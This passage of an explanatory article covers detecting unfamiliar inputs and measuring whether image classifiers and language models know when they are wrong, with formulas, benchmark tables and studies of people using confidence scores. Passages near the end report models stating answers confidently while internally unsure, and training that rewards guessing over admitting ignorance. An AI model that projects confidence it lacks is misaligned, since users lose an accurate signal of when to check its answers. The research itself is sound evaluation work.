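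Under the earlier stakes, where a right answer gains 1 point and a wrong one loses 9, following answers with confidence above 90% gains an average of 0.84 points per answer on the original set and 0.30 on the hand-captured set. At the other five hospitals, it loses an average of 2.15 points per answer. Staff there would see the same "credible" label and have no sign that it had become unreliable.

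Even these results may overstate the model's performance, because Jing and colleagues revised it after seeing how an earlier version did on both outside sets. They also tested some images of moulds that the network hadn't learned, and its confidence stayed below 40%, which is encouraging, though they don't say how many images they used. However, its confidence was often too high for familiar moulds in unfamiliar pictures.

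### How detectors work

A separate detector could warn staff that an image is unfamiliar. It scores how unfamiliar each image is and flags those that score above a threshold. Developers can choose from many detection methods, most of which are variations on a few ideas. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) tested 40 methods in 3,795 configurations.

The simplest reuses the largest softmax probability:

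$$s(x) = 1 - \max_k p_k$$

The animal photograph, which the model rated 66% likely to be a cat, has a strangeness score of 0.34. The developer might set the threshold so that 95% of familiar inputs fall below it. Li and colleagues report that this 2016 method is still competitive with more elaborate ones.

Ensembles can also use the disagreement among their networks. For a classifier, the calculation uses entropy instead of variance. Entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability and highest when the classes share it equally. With M networks, class probabilities p_m from network m and average probabilities p̄, the entropy of the average splits in two:

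$$H(\bar{p}) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m) + \text{disagreement}, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

If two networks each assign 50% to cat and 50% to dog, the total uncertainty is 1 bit, and none of it comes from disagreement. If one assigns 90% to cat and the other 90% to dog, the average is still 50% each and the total is still 1 bit, but 0.53 bits come from disagreement because each network assigns a high probability to a different answer. Dropout sampling applies the same formula to repeated runs of one network instead of separate networks.

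Other detectors use the layer before the logits, where the network represents each input as a list of numbers called features. The developer finds the average features μ_c of each class c in the training data, and a covariance matrix Σ that describes how features usually vary within a class. For an input with features f(x), the score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

$$D(x) = \min_c\,(f(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f(x)-\mu_c)$$

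Squared Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input is from the average of the training data, relative to the data's normal variation. A gap of 5 counts as 25 in a direction where the standard deviation is 1, but only 0.25 where it is 10. A simpler method measures the distance to the k-th nearest training example. According to *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026), this method achieved state-of-the-art results in 2022.

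The energy score uses the overall size of the logits, which softmax discards:

$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k/T}$$

With T = 1, the animal photograph has an energy of −2.42. Adding 5 to all three logits lowers the energy to −7.42 but leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. Familiar inputs tend to produce larger logits and therefore lower energy, so the detector flags inputs with high energy.

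All these scores can work with a network that has had only ordinary training. Outlier exposure changes the training itself. The network sees familiar examples with their labels, along with outliers, for which the target is an equal probability for every class:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{familiar}}\bigl[\ell(f(x), y)\bigr] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{outlier}}\bigl[\ell(f(x'), u)\bigr]$$

Here f(x) is the network's output, ℓ is the usual classification loss, u gives every class equal probability, and α sets how much the outliers count. With three classes, the network learns to give each about 33% for an outlier. The outliers can come from another collection, or the developer can synthesise them, as in *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (Du, 2025). Another option is to add a class for "none of these".

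A network can also learn to output its own confidence. DeVries and Taylor (2018), in *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, compare their method to an exam in which students can ask for hints but lose marks for doing so. The network outputs a confidence c between 0 and 1, and training mixes its answer with the correct one in the proportions c and 1 − c. A lower c gives the network more of the correct answer but increases a penalty in the loss, which is proportional to −log c. The network therefore does best by lowering c only where it would probably have been wrong. After training, the developer treats a low c as a warning that the input may be unfamiliar. The method outperformed the softmax method in almost all their tests.

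### Results on near and far inputs

The following results for near and far inputs come from Valdenegro-Toro's notes and from experiments by Li and colleagues (2025).

| Familiar inputs | Unfamiliar inputs | Near or far | Strangeness score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | Clothing | Far | Entropy with dropout sampling | 0.97 |
| ImageNet photographs that fit several labels | Photographs of classes not in ImageNet | Near | Softmax and related scores | About 0.6 |
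| Aeroplanes, cats and trucks | Dogs | Near | Mahalanobis distance | 0.54 |

The near tests are hard because Li and colleagues designed them to expose weaknesses, but their broader results are also poor. They tested 14 models trained on ImageNet, with thresholds set to accept 95% of familiar images. On average, the softmax, energy and similar scores also accepted more than 60% of the unfamiliar images. In a test on text, a language model that judged with 96% accuracy whether one sentence follows from another accepted more than 90% of the examples from two other text collections.

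Detection improves only slowly as models and their training data grow. Li and colleagues estimated the best possible result by training a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, although a real detector has no unfamiliar images to train on. Even with a very large model trained on internet-scale data, this classifier's AUROC on near inputs stayed below 0.95, and the best real detector did worse. They call the remaining error irreducible, but that is too strong, because a more flexible classifier might find differences that the linear one missed.

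### Why some unfamiliar inputs get high confidence

The AUROC of 0.97 for digits and clothing means that in about 3% of pairs, the detector scores a picture of clothing as more familiar than a digit. Valdenegro-Toro shows the extreme cases: some clothing gets very low entropy because the network classifies it as a digit with high confidence, and some badly formed digits get high entropy.

As with the aeroplane labelled "cat", the clothing may have features that the network uses to tell its classes apart. A trouser leg might look like the vertical stroke of a 1. As Du explains, ordinary training minimises errors on familiar data and assumes that all future data will be like it, so nothing stops the network from being confident on unfamiliar data.

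Models can fail to recognise a whole category of unfamiliar inputs. When Li and colleagues gave ImageNet models pictures of striped textures, their uncertainty scores looked just like those for familiar photographs, and every uncertainty-based detector the researchers tried did about as well as guessing.

### Why most warnings can be false

Even a good detector can produce mostly false warnings if unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose that 1% of inputs are unfamiliar, and that a detector flags 95% of those and 5% of familiar ones. Out of 10,000 inputs:

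| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Familiar | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 590 warnings are true, or about 16%. In general, with a share π of unfamiliar inputs, a detection rate d and a false-alarm rate f, the share of true warnings is

$$\frac{d\pi}{d\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

If 10% of inputs were unfamiliar, 68% of the same detector's warnings would be correct. If only 1% were unfamiliar, the developer would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to just under 1% for half the warnings to be correct. A detector that matched the average results on ImageNet would catch fewer than 40% of unfamiliar images at a 5% false-alarm rate, so if 1% of inputs were unfamiliar, at most about 7% of its warnings would be correct. AUROC doesn't reflect any of this because it doesn't depend on how common unfamiliar inputs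 are.

If someone submits one photograph a day, the detector in the table would give a warning about every 17 days and a true one about every 105 days. A user who checked each warning with an expert would usually learn that the photograph was ordinary, and would then have good reason to pay less attention to later warnings, including the true ones. A user who never checks can't learn that most warnings are false, and may take every warning to mean that the answer is wrong.

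A warning that is usually false can still be worth acting on. In the example, it raises the chance that the input is unfamiliar from 1% to 16%. Suppose the system is right on 95% of familiar inputs, whether flagged or not, and always wrong on unfamiliar ones. After a warning, the answer has about an 80% chance of being right. Someone who needs at least a 90% chance should now reject it, while someone who needs only 50% should still follow it. The word "unfamiliar" alone doesn't give them enough information to decide.

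When a new hospital uses the mould identifier, every image comes from an unfamiliar source. A good detector would correctly flag nearly all of them, but staff would learn only that the system doesn't suit their hospital. A single message to whoever installs the system would be more useful than a warning on each image.

### Limits on what a detector can learn

Better detectors would reduce false alarms, but any method that learns from familiar data alone faces mathematical limits. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove that, in general, no method can approach the best achievable performance for every kind of unfamiliar input it might meet, even as its training data grows. This is impossible, for example, when familiar and unfamiliar inputs can look the same.

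Suppose a harmless rash in the training data sometimes looks exactly like a disease that isn't in the data. The system should name the harmless rash at a clinic that never sees the disease, but flag the same picture at a clinic where the disease is common. The training data are identical in both cases and contain nothing about how common the disease will be, so no method can learn the right choice for both clinics.

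Fang and colleagues show that detection can be unlearnable even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap. For one standard type of neural network, it is then learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. They also identify cases where detection is learnable, including images whose content and style both differ clearly from the training data, which fits the better results on far inputs. They conclude that no single detector should be expected to work everywhere and that different settings need different methods.

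Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider the existing theory too pessimistic, since detection works reasonably well in practice. They distinguish uniform learnability, where one amount of data must be enough for every case, from non-uniform learnability, where the amount may vary. Several cases that are impossible under the uniform requirement become possible under the weaker one, and the paper gives algorithms for these. However, a developer who doesn't know what unfamiliar inputs will turn up may still not know whether there is enough data.

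### Whether detectors answer the wrong question

Li and colleagues make the more basic objection that common detectors measure the wrong thing. They distinguish an uncertain label from an unfamiliar input, and argue that a classifier's features are a poor guide to whether an input came from a different source. In the failure on dogs, the network had learned to separate aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which doesn't require telling cats from dogs, so its features for the two animals overlapped almost completely. Any detector that uses those features has the same problem.

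The paper then answers several possible objections, one of which is that developers could choose better features. Keeping only the most useful features raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis method by more than ten percentage points on average, but the best features for one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others. A developer who doesn't know which unfamiliar inputs the model will receive therefore can't tell which features to keep.

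Epistemic uncertainty about the network's settings shrinks as familiar data accumulates. With unlimited familiar data it would disappear, although unfamiliar inputs would still exist. This weakens another reply, that epistemic uncertainty is the right thing to measure because it should be higher for inputs further from the training data. Li and colleagues tested a simple version of this problem with aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, and found that detection got worse as the training set grew.

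Adding a "none of these" class is a more direct way to detect unfamiliar inputs, but it works only if the examples in that class resemble the unfamiliar inputs the system will meet. A network trained to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "none of these", could identify bottles and cans as unfamiliar but did badly on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

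Generative models, which learn how probable each input is without needing labels, can also fail to recognise unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues found that models that fitted familiar images better were sometimes worse at detecting unfamiliar ones. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) also notes that raw probabilities can rank inputs wrongly because they are sensitive to low-level details of the data.

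The objection is a convincing argument against guarantees, but detectors can still be useful. The same paper acknowledges that training on many classes generally improves detection, and some detectors do well on inputs far from the training data. Whether an input truly comes from another source also matters less to users than to researchers. If a detector flags a familiar photograph that is too ambiguous to label, researchers count that as an error, but the user still benefits from the warning. Users are harmed when an unfamiliar input gets a confident wrong answer, and the objection applies in full to those cases.

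### Detecting a shift or coping with it

Often a user just needs the system to keep working, without a warning. If a clinic buys a new camera, a correct answer is more useful than a message that the pictures look different. Li and colleagues therefore separate detection from generalisation, which means performing well on inputs that differ from the training data. Designing for generalisation can make detection harder. Developers try to keep a network's output the same when an object moves within the picture or the lighting changes, and if they succeed, that output can't be used to detect the change.

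Training a network to detect unfamiliar inputs can also harm generalisation. When Li and colleagues used outlier exposure on CIFAR-10, it improved detection on most tests with new classes. But accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points on altered images of the familiar classes. The training had lowered the network's confidence on a wide range of images, including some that it should have recognised.

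Whether detecting unfamiliar inputs matters more than answering them correctly depends on whether a right answer is possible. If a species is missing from a plant app's training data, the app cannot name it, however robust it is, and can only warn the user or abstain. Similarly, if a photograph of the retina is too poor for anyone to read, the system should reject it. But when the picture is usable and the right answer is one the system can give, fixing the system is better than having it warn or abstain.

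Jing and colleagues corrected the colour, brightness and contrast of the images given to their mould identifier, and the table shows the results after this correction. Before it, answers above 90% confidence were right 99.92% of the time on the original test set but only 43.93% of the time on the hand-captured one. The network appears to have relied on the look of the scanner's images as well as the shape of the mould. The correction slightly lowered the accuracy of these answers on the original set, to 98.44%, and raised it to 93.00% on the hand-captured set. At the five other hospitals, it rose only from 53.13% to 68.46%, so nearly a third of the high-confidence answers there were still wrong.

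## Tests of whether language models know when they are wrong

The mould identifier picks one of nine groups, so each answer comes with a probability. A chatbot answers in free text, which is normally all its user sees, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*. They found no calibration results in the release documents of nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, though they allow that they may have missed isolated cases. Much of the evidence therefore comes from outside researchers, who first have to get a confidence score out of the model.

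### Three ways to get a confidence score

One way is to read the model's own probabilities. A language model writes one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and computes a probability for each. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer. For a question q and an answer made up of the tokens a₁ to a_n, that is

$$P(a_1 \ldots a_n \mid q) = P(a_1 \mid q)\; P(a_2 \mid q, a_1) \cdots P(a_n \mid q, a_1, \ldots, a_{n-1})$$

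In a multiple-choice test, the answer is a single letter, and the probability the model assigns to that letter can serve as the confidence score. Longer answers are harder to score because the product of the token probabilities shrinks with length. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give a product of 0.35, so researchers often correct for length by taking the tenth root, which gives 0.9. The model may also split its probability between two wordings of the same answer, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", which lowers the score of each.

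Another problem with written reasoning is that once a model has written that the answer must be C, the letter C is very likely to come next, whether or not it is right. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, a preregistered test of eleven models from 2024 and 2025.

Another way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it for a percentage or a label such as "high". A hybrid method, P(True), is to ask the model whether a proposed answer is correct and then read the probability it assigns to the word "True".

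Finally, one can ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reports a test in which DeepSeek-V3 was asked for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the paper's authors, and told to answer only if it knew. Three attempts in May 2025 produced 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The real date is in autumn. The disagreement is a clear warning against trusting any of these answers, but someone who saw only one would have had no particular reason to doubt it.

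Agreement between repeated answers can also mislead. In ten trials, the same model said that DEEPSEEK, which has one D, contains either two or three, so at least five trials gave the same wrong number.

A chatbot user can ask for its confidence as a percentage, or repeat the question in several new conversations. Token probabilities generally require programming access, and even with it, Michael and colleagues couldn't get usable ones for DeepSeek's models or OpenAI's o3.

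Methods of measuring confidence can give different results for the same model. Michael and colleagues found that stated percentages were often slightly better calibrated than token probabilities for GPT-4o and two Llama models. On a multiple-choice test in African languages, *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) found that stated confidence was worse calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.561 compared with 0.429 for token probabilities. In English the two were about equal. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that P(True) separated right answers from wrong ones well in conversations, but hardly changed when the researchers repeated the question or agreed with the answer. A good result for one kind of score is therefore weak evidence about another. Stated percentages matter most here because users can ask for them.

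### Fifteen models and one human tester

Several tests of stated percentages use the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome:

$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Here p_i is the confidence in answer i, and y_i is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A lower score is better, and 0 is perfect. An answer given with 90% confidence adds 0.01 to the sum if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong.

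Suppose that an answer's true chance of being right is q. The expected penalty for stating p is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The first term is zero only when p equals q, so overconfidence and underconfidence both worsen the score. The second term remains even when the confidence is accurate, and it is largest when q is 50%. A model can lower it only by giving answers whose chances of being right are closer to 0 or 1, or by distinguishing right answers from wrong ones more sharply. The Brier score therefore measures both calibration and discrimination. If 70 of 100 answers are right, stating 0.7 for all of them gives a score of 0.21. Stating 0.99 for the right answers and 0.98 for the wrong ones separates them perfectly but gives a worse score of 0.29, because the confidence in the wrong answers is so high.

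ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, published in July, put 200 private multiple-choice questions to 15 models, three times each. The questions covered spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, exact words from well-known texts, and "unknowable" facts such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. One volunteer answered the same questions with internet access and a minute for each.

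The table gives some of the results. The last column is the Brier score each model would have got if it had always given its overall accuracy as its confidence.

| | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score | Brier score with constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human tester | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
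| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

The volunteer nearly matched the two best models despite getting fewer answers right, because the volunteer's confidence better separated good answers from bad ones, as the difference between the last two columns shows. The test included only one person, so it can't establish how people in general compare with these models.

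ffrench-Constant and colleagues also compare the models with someone who guesses at random and always states 25%, which gives 0.1875. Five of the fifteen models did worse. That sounds damning, but the baseline flatters the guesser. A model that is right 70% of the time and always says so gets 0.21, and its answers are far more useful. Against the fairer standard of constant confidence, four of those five models did about as well or better. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was the real failure, since its users would have been better off with the same percentage on every answer.

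### High confidence with buried evidence

Much of what people now ask of chatbots, such as searching files and combining information from several of them, is unlike answering multiple-choice questions. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested six models on this kind of work in September. Each acted as a junior analyst with a folder of invented financial documents. The 41 questions required linking facts from different files, and each model attempted them three times in two conditions. In one, the folder held only the relevant documents, and in the other, those documents were mixed in with others. Each model had to state its confidence from 0 to 100.

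The table covers only the answers with stated confidence of 90 or more.

| Model and folder | Answers at 90 or more | Average confidence | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, relevant documents | 123 of 123 | 98.5% | 82.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, full folder | 118 of 123 | 98.4% | 81.4% |
| Claude Fable 5, relevant documents | 97 of 123 | 94.5% | 94.8% |
| Claude Fable 5, full folder | 81 of 118 | 93.5% | 88.9% |

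GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence was about 16 points too high and almost never varied, so it gave users little help in choosing which answers to check. Claude Fable 5 was well calibrated at the top of the scale but not lower down. With the full folder, only 65% of the 26 answers it gave with a confidence of 80 to 89 were right. Still, a user who checked those answers first would have found more errors.

If a user gains 1 point from a right answer and loses 9 from a wrong one, following every answer at 90 or above in the easier condition would lose them an average of 0.71 points per answer with GPT-5.6 Sol and gain them 0.48 with Claude Fable 5. With the full folder, they would lose an average of 0.11 points per answer even with Claude Fable 5.

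These gaps may be overstated. Sánchez later audited the automatic grader and found that it had marked some right answers wrong because of their wording, such as "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million". Across the six models, 72% of the wrong answers had confidence of at least 80, but the share fell to about 50% under a provisional regrading. The sample is also small, since asking 41 questions three times each gives less information than asking 123 different ones. Even so, wrong answers with high confidence were common.

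The results also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) dates the newer Fable to 9 November, two months after the test. Readers can't apply Sánchez's figures to that model, or to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4.

### Predicting success on open problems

A user may also want to know whether a task is worth giving to a model. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega et al., 2026) tested whether a model can predict this in research mathematics. In August, the researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving, and state a probability for each. The model then worked on them until 1 September.

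The researchers excluded 13 entries, some because they were already solved and others because their statements were faulty. The model's stated probabilities of success on the remaining 87 averaged 61.7%, which implied about 54 successes. It solved nine (10.3%), with computer-checked proofs.

| Stated chance of success | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
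| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 0 |

The Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 that the model would have got by stating 50% every time. But the model's ranking of the problems was informative, with an AUROC of 0.714. The 17 problems with a stated chance of 75% or more had a success rate of 24%, compared with 7% for the rest. A mathematician with time for only a few problems would have done well to start with those the model rated highest. The AUROC is imprecise because there were only nine successes, some of which used related proofs. A standard approximation gives a range from barely above 0.5 to about 0.9.

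The design also makes the overconfidence look worse, because the model picked the problems using its own estimates and so favoured those where it had overestimated its chances. The average gap might well have been smaller on 87 problems chosen by somebody else. The model made these forecasts before starting work, whereas a chatbot user usually wants to know whether an answer already on the screen is right.

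### Confidence in the model's own answers

When a language model rates an existing answer, its rating can depend on who appears to have written the answer. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) gave six openly available models a question and a possible answer, placed either in the model's own turn of the conversation or in the user's. The models then rated the chance that the answer was correct.

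On a widely used multiple-choice test of general knowledge, average confidence was higher when the answer appeared in the model's own turn than when it appeared in the user's. The difference was 16 points with P(True), 18 with percentages and 27 with verbal labels. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern, with differences of 8, 11 and 22 points. Models rated each of the four options separately, so the ratings should have added up to 100%. The average total ranged from about 198% to 315%, depending on the method, for answers in the model's turn, and from 135% to 243% for answers in the user's turn, which was closer to 100% but still too high.

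A simple remedy is for users to paste the model's answer into a message as if it were their own and ask how likely it is to be right. This should bring the percentage closer to the truth on average, but it may not do much to separate right answers from wrong ones, because the models raised their confidence in both when the answers were presented as the models' own. Many of those answers were also options that the researchers had planted and the model might never have chosen.

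### Why training may reward a guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* traces confident errors to two stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, but some facts in that text follow no pattern. A stranger's birthday, for example, can't be worked out from other people's birthdays. The paper proves that, for such facts, the error rate after pretraining is at least roughly the share that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model can be expected to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, because the number of facts that appear once is a good guide to how many never appear.

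The proof assumes that the model is calibrated, as does an earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). "Calibrated" there refers to the probabilities that a model gives to pieces of text, so it doesn't follow that a system with accurate confidence scores has to make things up. A program that looks up answers in a reliable database, and otherwise replies "I don't know", would never do so.

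Later training could teach a language model to say "I don't know", but most popular tests score that reply no better than a wrong answer. Guessing someone's birthday at random, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, therefore scores higher on average than admitting ignorance. Developers who train and select models to do well on these tests end up favoring models that guess.

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions it had to answer from memory. Mythos 5.1 gave more right answers, so it would have scored higher on a test that counted only those. But it also gave more wrong answers, and its net score was slightly lower.

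Calibration also appears to get worse after pretraining. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reproduces OpenAI's 2023 charts showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared the six open models before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Accuracy rose by 3.7 points on average, but calibration error rose by 13 points.

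Neither comparison isolates test scoring as the cause. Instruction tuning changes many things at once, and Michael and colleagues suggest that people who rate answers during training may prefer confident ones. He and colleagues' model is better evidence for the role of scoring. Its abstention rate responded to explicit penalties for wrong answers, which shows that rewards can change how often a model declines to answer.

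### Models that are not confident enough

In Michael and colleagues' test, the models' average confidence across all tasks was 88% and their accuracy was 79%, but most of the models were underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension. This suggests that training did not teach models to sound sure of everything, since they would then be overconfident on easy questions as well as hard ones.

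The researchers asked models to predict the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and current age, and to estimate the chance that the prediction would fall within a certain number of years of the truth. This let them vary the difficulty without changing the type of question. The real chances came from official US life tables. With a margin of one year, the models' average estimate was 34.2%, while the real figure was 9.6%. With a margin of twenty years, their average estimate was 80.5%, and the real figure was 92.0%.

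The actual chance of being right rose by 82 points from the hardest version to the easiest, but confidence rose by only 46. People show the same pattern, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. Michael and colleagues explain it by treating confidence as a noisy signal that responds too little to difficulty. Such a signal produces overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones, even without any reward for bluffing.

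This weakens a broad version of the training argument but not the narrower one in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. A test that marks only the answer rewards a model for answering, whatever confidence it states. On the unknowable questions in ffrench-Constant and colleagues' test, the leading models picked an option and stated about 25% confidence, although they were right more often than that. Models can therefore guess while stating modest confidence, though this test's format required them to guess.

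Newer training methods have not always made stated confidence less reliable, either. On the lifespan questions, models trained to reason before answering had an average calibration error of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for ordinary chat models. The reasoning models may have benefited from a task where the right probability can be calculated. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that training for accuracy must make stated confidence unreliable. The incentive argument better explains why models rarely say "I don't know" than why a given percentage is too high.

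A model's stated confidence can also differ from its actual confidence within a single answer. In July 2026 Anthropic reported a surprising number of cases in which Claude Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure about. In such cases the model has some usable sign of doubt, but the user doesn't see it.

### Unfamiliar inputs when the training data is secret

Researchers can test an image classifier on unfamiliar inputs by leaving dogs out of the training set and then showing it a dog. Outsiders can't do this with a commercial language model. Anthropic, for example, did not disclose the training data of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to DeepLearning.AI's June 2026 article *Behold Mythos!* It is also unclear what should count as unfamiliar to a model trained on so much text. A question may be new even though the data contain every fact needed to answer it, or its wording may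 be familiar even though the answer has changed. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives the riddle about a pound of feathers and a pound of lead as a possible example of an unfamiliar question, but the riddle is so old that the data could just as plausibly contain it many times.

Researchers therefore use substitutes that each capture part of the idea. If a conjecture really is open, the model can't have memorised a published solution. But it proved hard to ensure that conjectures were open, and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra described five as open that other mathematicians had already settled. The invented documents in Sánchez's test contain facts the model can't have seen before, but their style is familiar and the answers are in the folder. By contrast, the question about the kiosk in Madrid is ordinary, but the model almost certainly lacks the information to answer it.

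Unanswerable questions can test abstention, since the right response is to decline. A model could pass by declining everything, so the test also needs questions that it can answer. Doing well on tests of calibration doesn't guarantee doing well on tests of abstention, or vice versa. Reasoning was associated with better calibration on the lifespan questions, but ffrench-Constant and colleagues cite a 2025 benchmark, AbstentionBench, in which training models to reason could make them worse at declining unanswerable questions.

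Questions in languages that are scarce in training data are perhaps the closest substitute for what many users encounter. They have right answers that the model can produce, but it has probably learned from far less text in those languages. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* found a gap between the two kinds of score in the African languages but not in English. The stated percentage, which is the score a chatbot user can get, was further from the truth.

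## Experiments in which people see a confidence score

Even an accurate score is useful only if it helps people make better decisions. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, found that people can act on a score without deciding any better. They gave 72 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online job site, eight facts about a person from the 1994 US census, such as age and occupation, and asked them to predict whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year.

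After 20 practice rounds, participants made 40 predictions for small bonuses. Each time, they first answered alone, then received information from an AI model and chose between their own prediction and the model's. Half of them also saw a well-calibrated confidence score, for example that the model was right 8 times out of 10 on similar people. After each round, everyone learned whether they and the model had been right.

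### Better reliance without better decisions

Without scores, participants switched to the model's prediction about equally often at every level of confidence. With scores, they switched more often when the model's confidence was above 80%, and apparently a little less often when it was below 60%. This difference was large, accounting for about 20% of the variation in switching once other effects were set aside. It held even in groups that had to decide whether to hand the question to the model before seeing its answer. But showing scores did not significantly improve the accuracy of the final predictions.

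If participants had adopted the model's answer to these yes-or-no questions whenever they disagreed with it, their accuracy would have risen from 65% to 75%, matching the model's. To do better, they would have needed to identify cases where their own judgement was better than the model's. But they were less accurate than the model at every level of confidence, including where the model was barely better than chance. When the model was highly confident, adopting its answer would have helped most, but participants already agreed with it in most of these cases. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people and the model tended to make errors on the same cases.

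The researchers tried to give some participants an advantage over the model by training a second version without marital status, the most informative of the eight facts, and telling participants that the model lacked it. This made no significant difference to how often people switched. Removing marital status lowered the model's accuracy only from 84% to 83%, so knowing it wasn't much of an advantage.

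*Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues, 2023) reports a more favourable result from an experiment with 445 people and three prediction tasks: income (from the same collection of census data), credit risk and whether a student would pass. One group worked alone, another saw the AI's prediction, and a third saw the prediction with a picture of its uncertainty. Everyone saw the right answer after each of 40 decisions.

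Seeing the prediction alone raised accuracy by more than one standard deviation of participants' scores. Adding the uncertainty raised it by about another quarter of a standard deviation, which only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049). People's confidence in their own answers matched their accuracy best when they saw both the prediction and its uncertainty. In a second experiment with 600 people, accuracy did not detectably differ between displays that showed a single probability and those that showed a range, or between displays that used a needle and those that used a pattern of dots.

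The uncertainty estimates in these experiments were unusually good. The researchers produced them by making 100 slightly altered copies of each case, running the model on all of them and looking at the spread of the results. They used the true answers to check the quality of the estimates before showing them to anyone. A developer can't make that check for a new case, and Marusich and colleagues say the procedure is not meant for real systems. The result applies to good uncertainty estimates, and they warn that poorer ones may not help.

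*Combining uncertainty information with AI recommendations supports calibration with domain knowledge* (Vasudevanallur Subramanian, Canfield and colleagues, 2023) used ordinary probabilities from an existing image classifier. In the study, 201 people tried to identify 32 plants and animals, first on their own and then with the classifier's labels listed in order of preference. About half also saw a percentage and a coloured bar beside each label. Participants were right 36% of the time on their own, 52% with the list alone, and 57% with the list and percentages. Always choosing the classifier's top label would have been right 59% of the time.

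Showing people the percentages raised their accuracy by five points but did not significantly raise their confidence, so they were less overconfident. However, for five of the 32 pictures, the classifier's five suggestions didn't include the right label. The researchers had added it with a probability below 1%, so anyone who trusted the percentages on those pictures would have been wrong.

### Agreement with a model that is unsure

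Showing uncertainty can also lead people to follow a prediction when it should make them cautious. In *When Does Uncertainty Matter?* (McGrath, Mehta and colleagues, 2020), 190 people estimated the monthly rent of seven apartments in Cambridge, Massachusetts, before and after seeing a model's estimate. One group saw only the estimate. The other four also saw a curve showing how likely each rent was according to the model. The curve was narrow, wide, lopsided or two-peaked, depending on the group.

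People who saw any of the curves ended up $49 closer to the model's estimate, on average, than people who saw none (p = 0.004). The narrow curve brought them closest, but the differences among all five conditions were only marginally significant (p = 0.07). People who saw the two-peaked curve also moved towards the estimate marked at its centre, which is worrying because that curve gives the estimate very little probability. If a model predicts that a rent will be either well below or well above $3,000, then $3,000 is a poor guess.

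The experiment measured agreement with the model rather than accuracy, so it can't show whether the curves improved anyone's estimates. The researchers drew the curves by hand to get the shapes they wanted, and they treated the model's estimates as the true rents when calculating bonuses. Participants received no feedback on the seven apartments.

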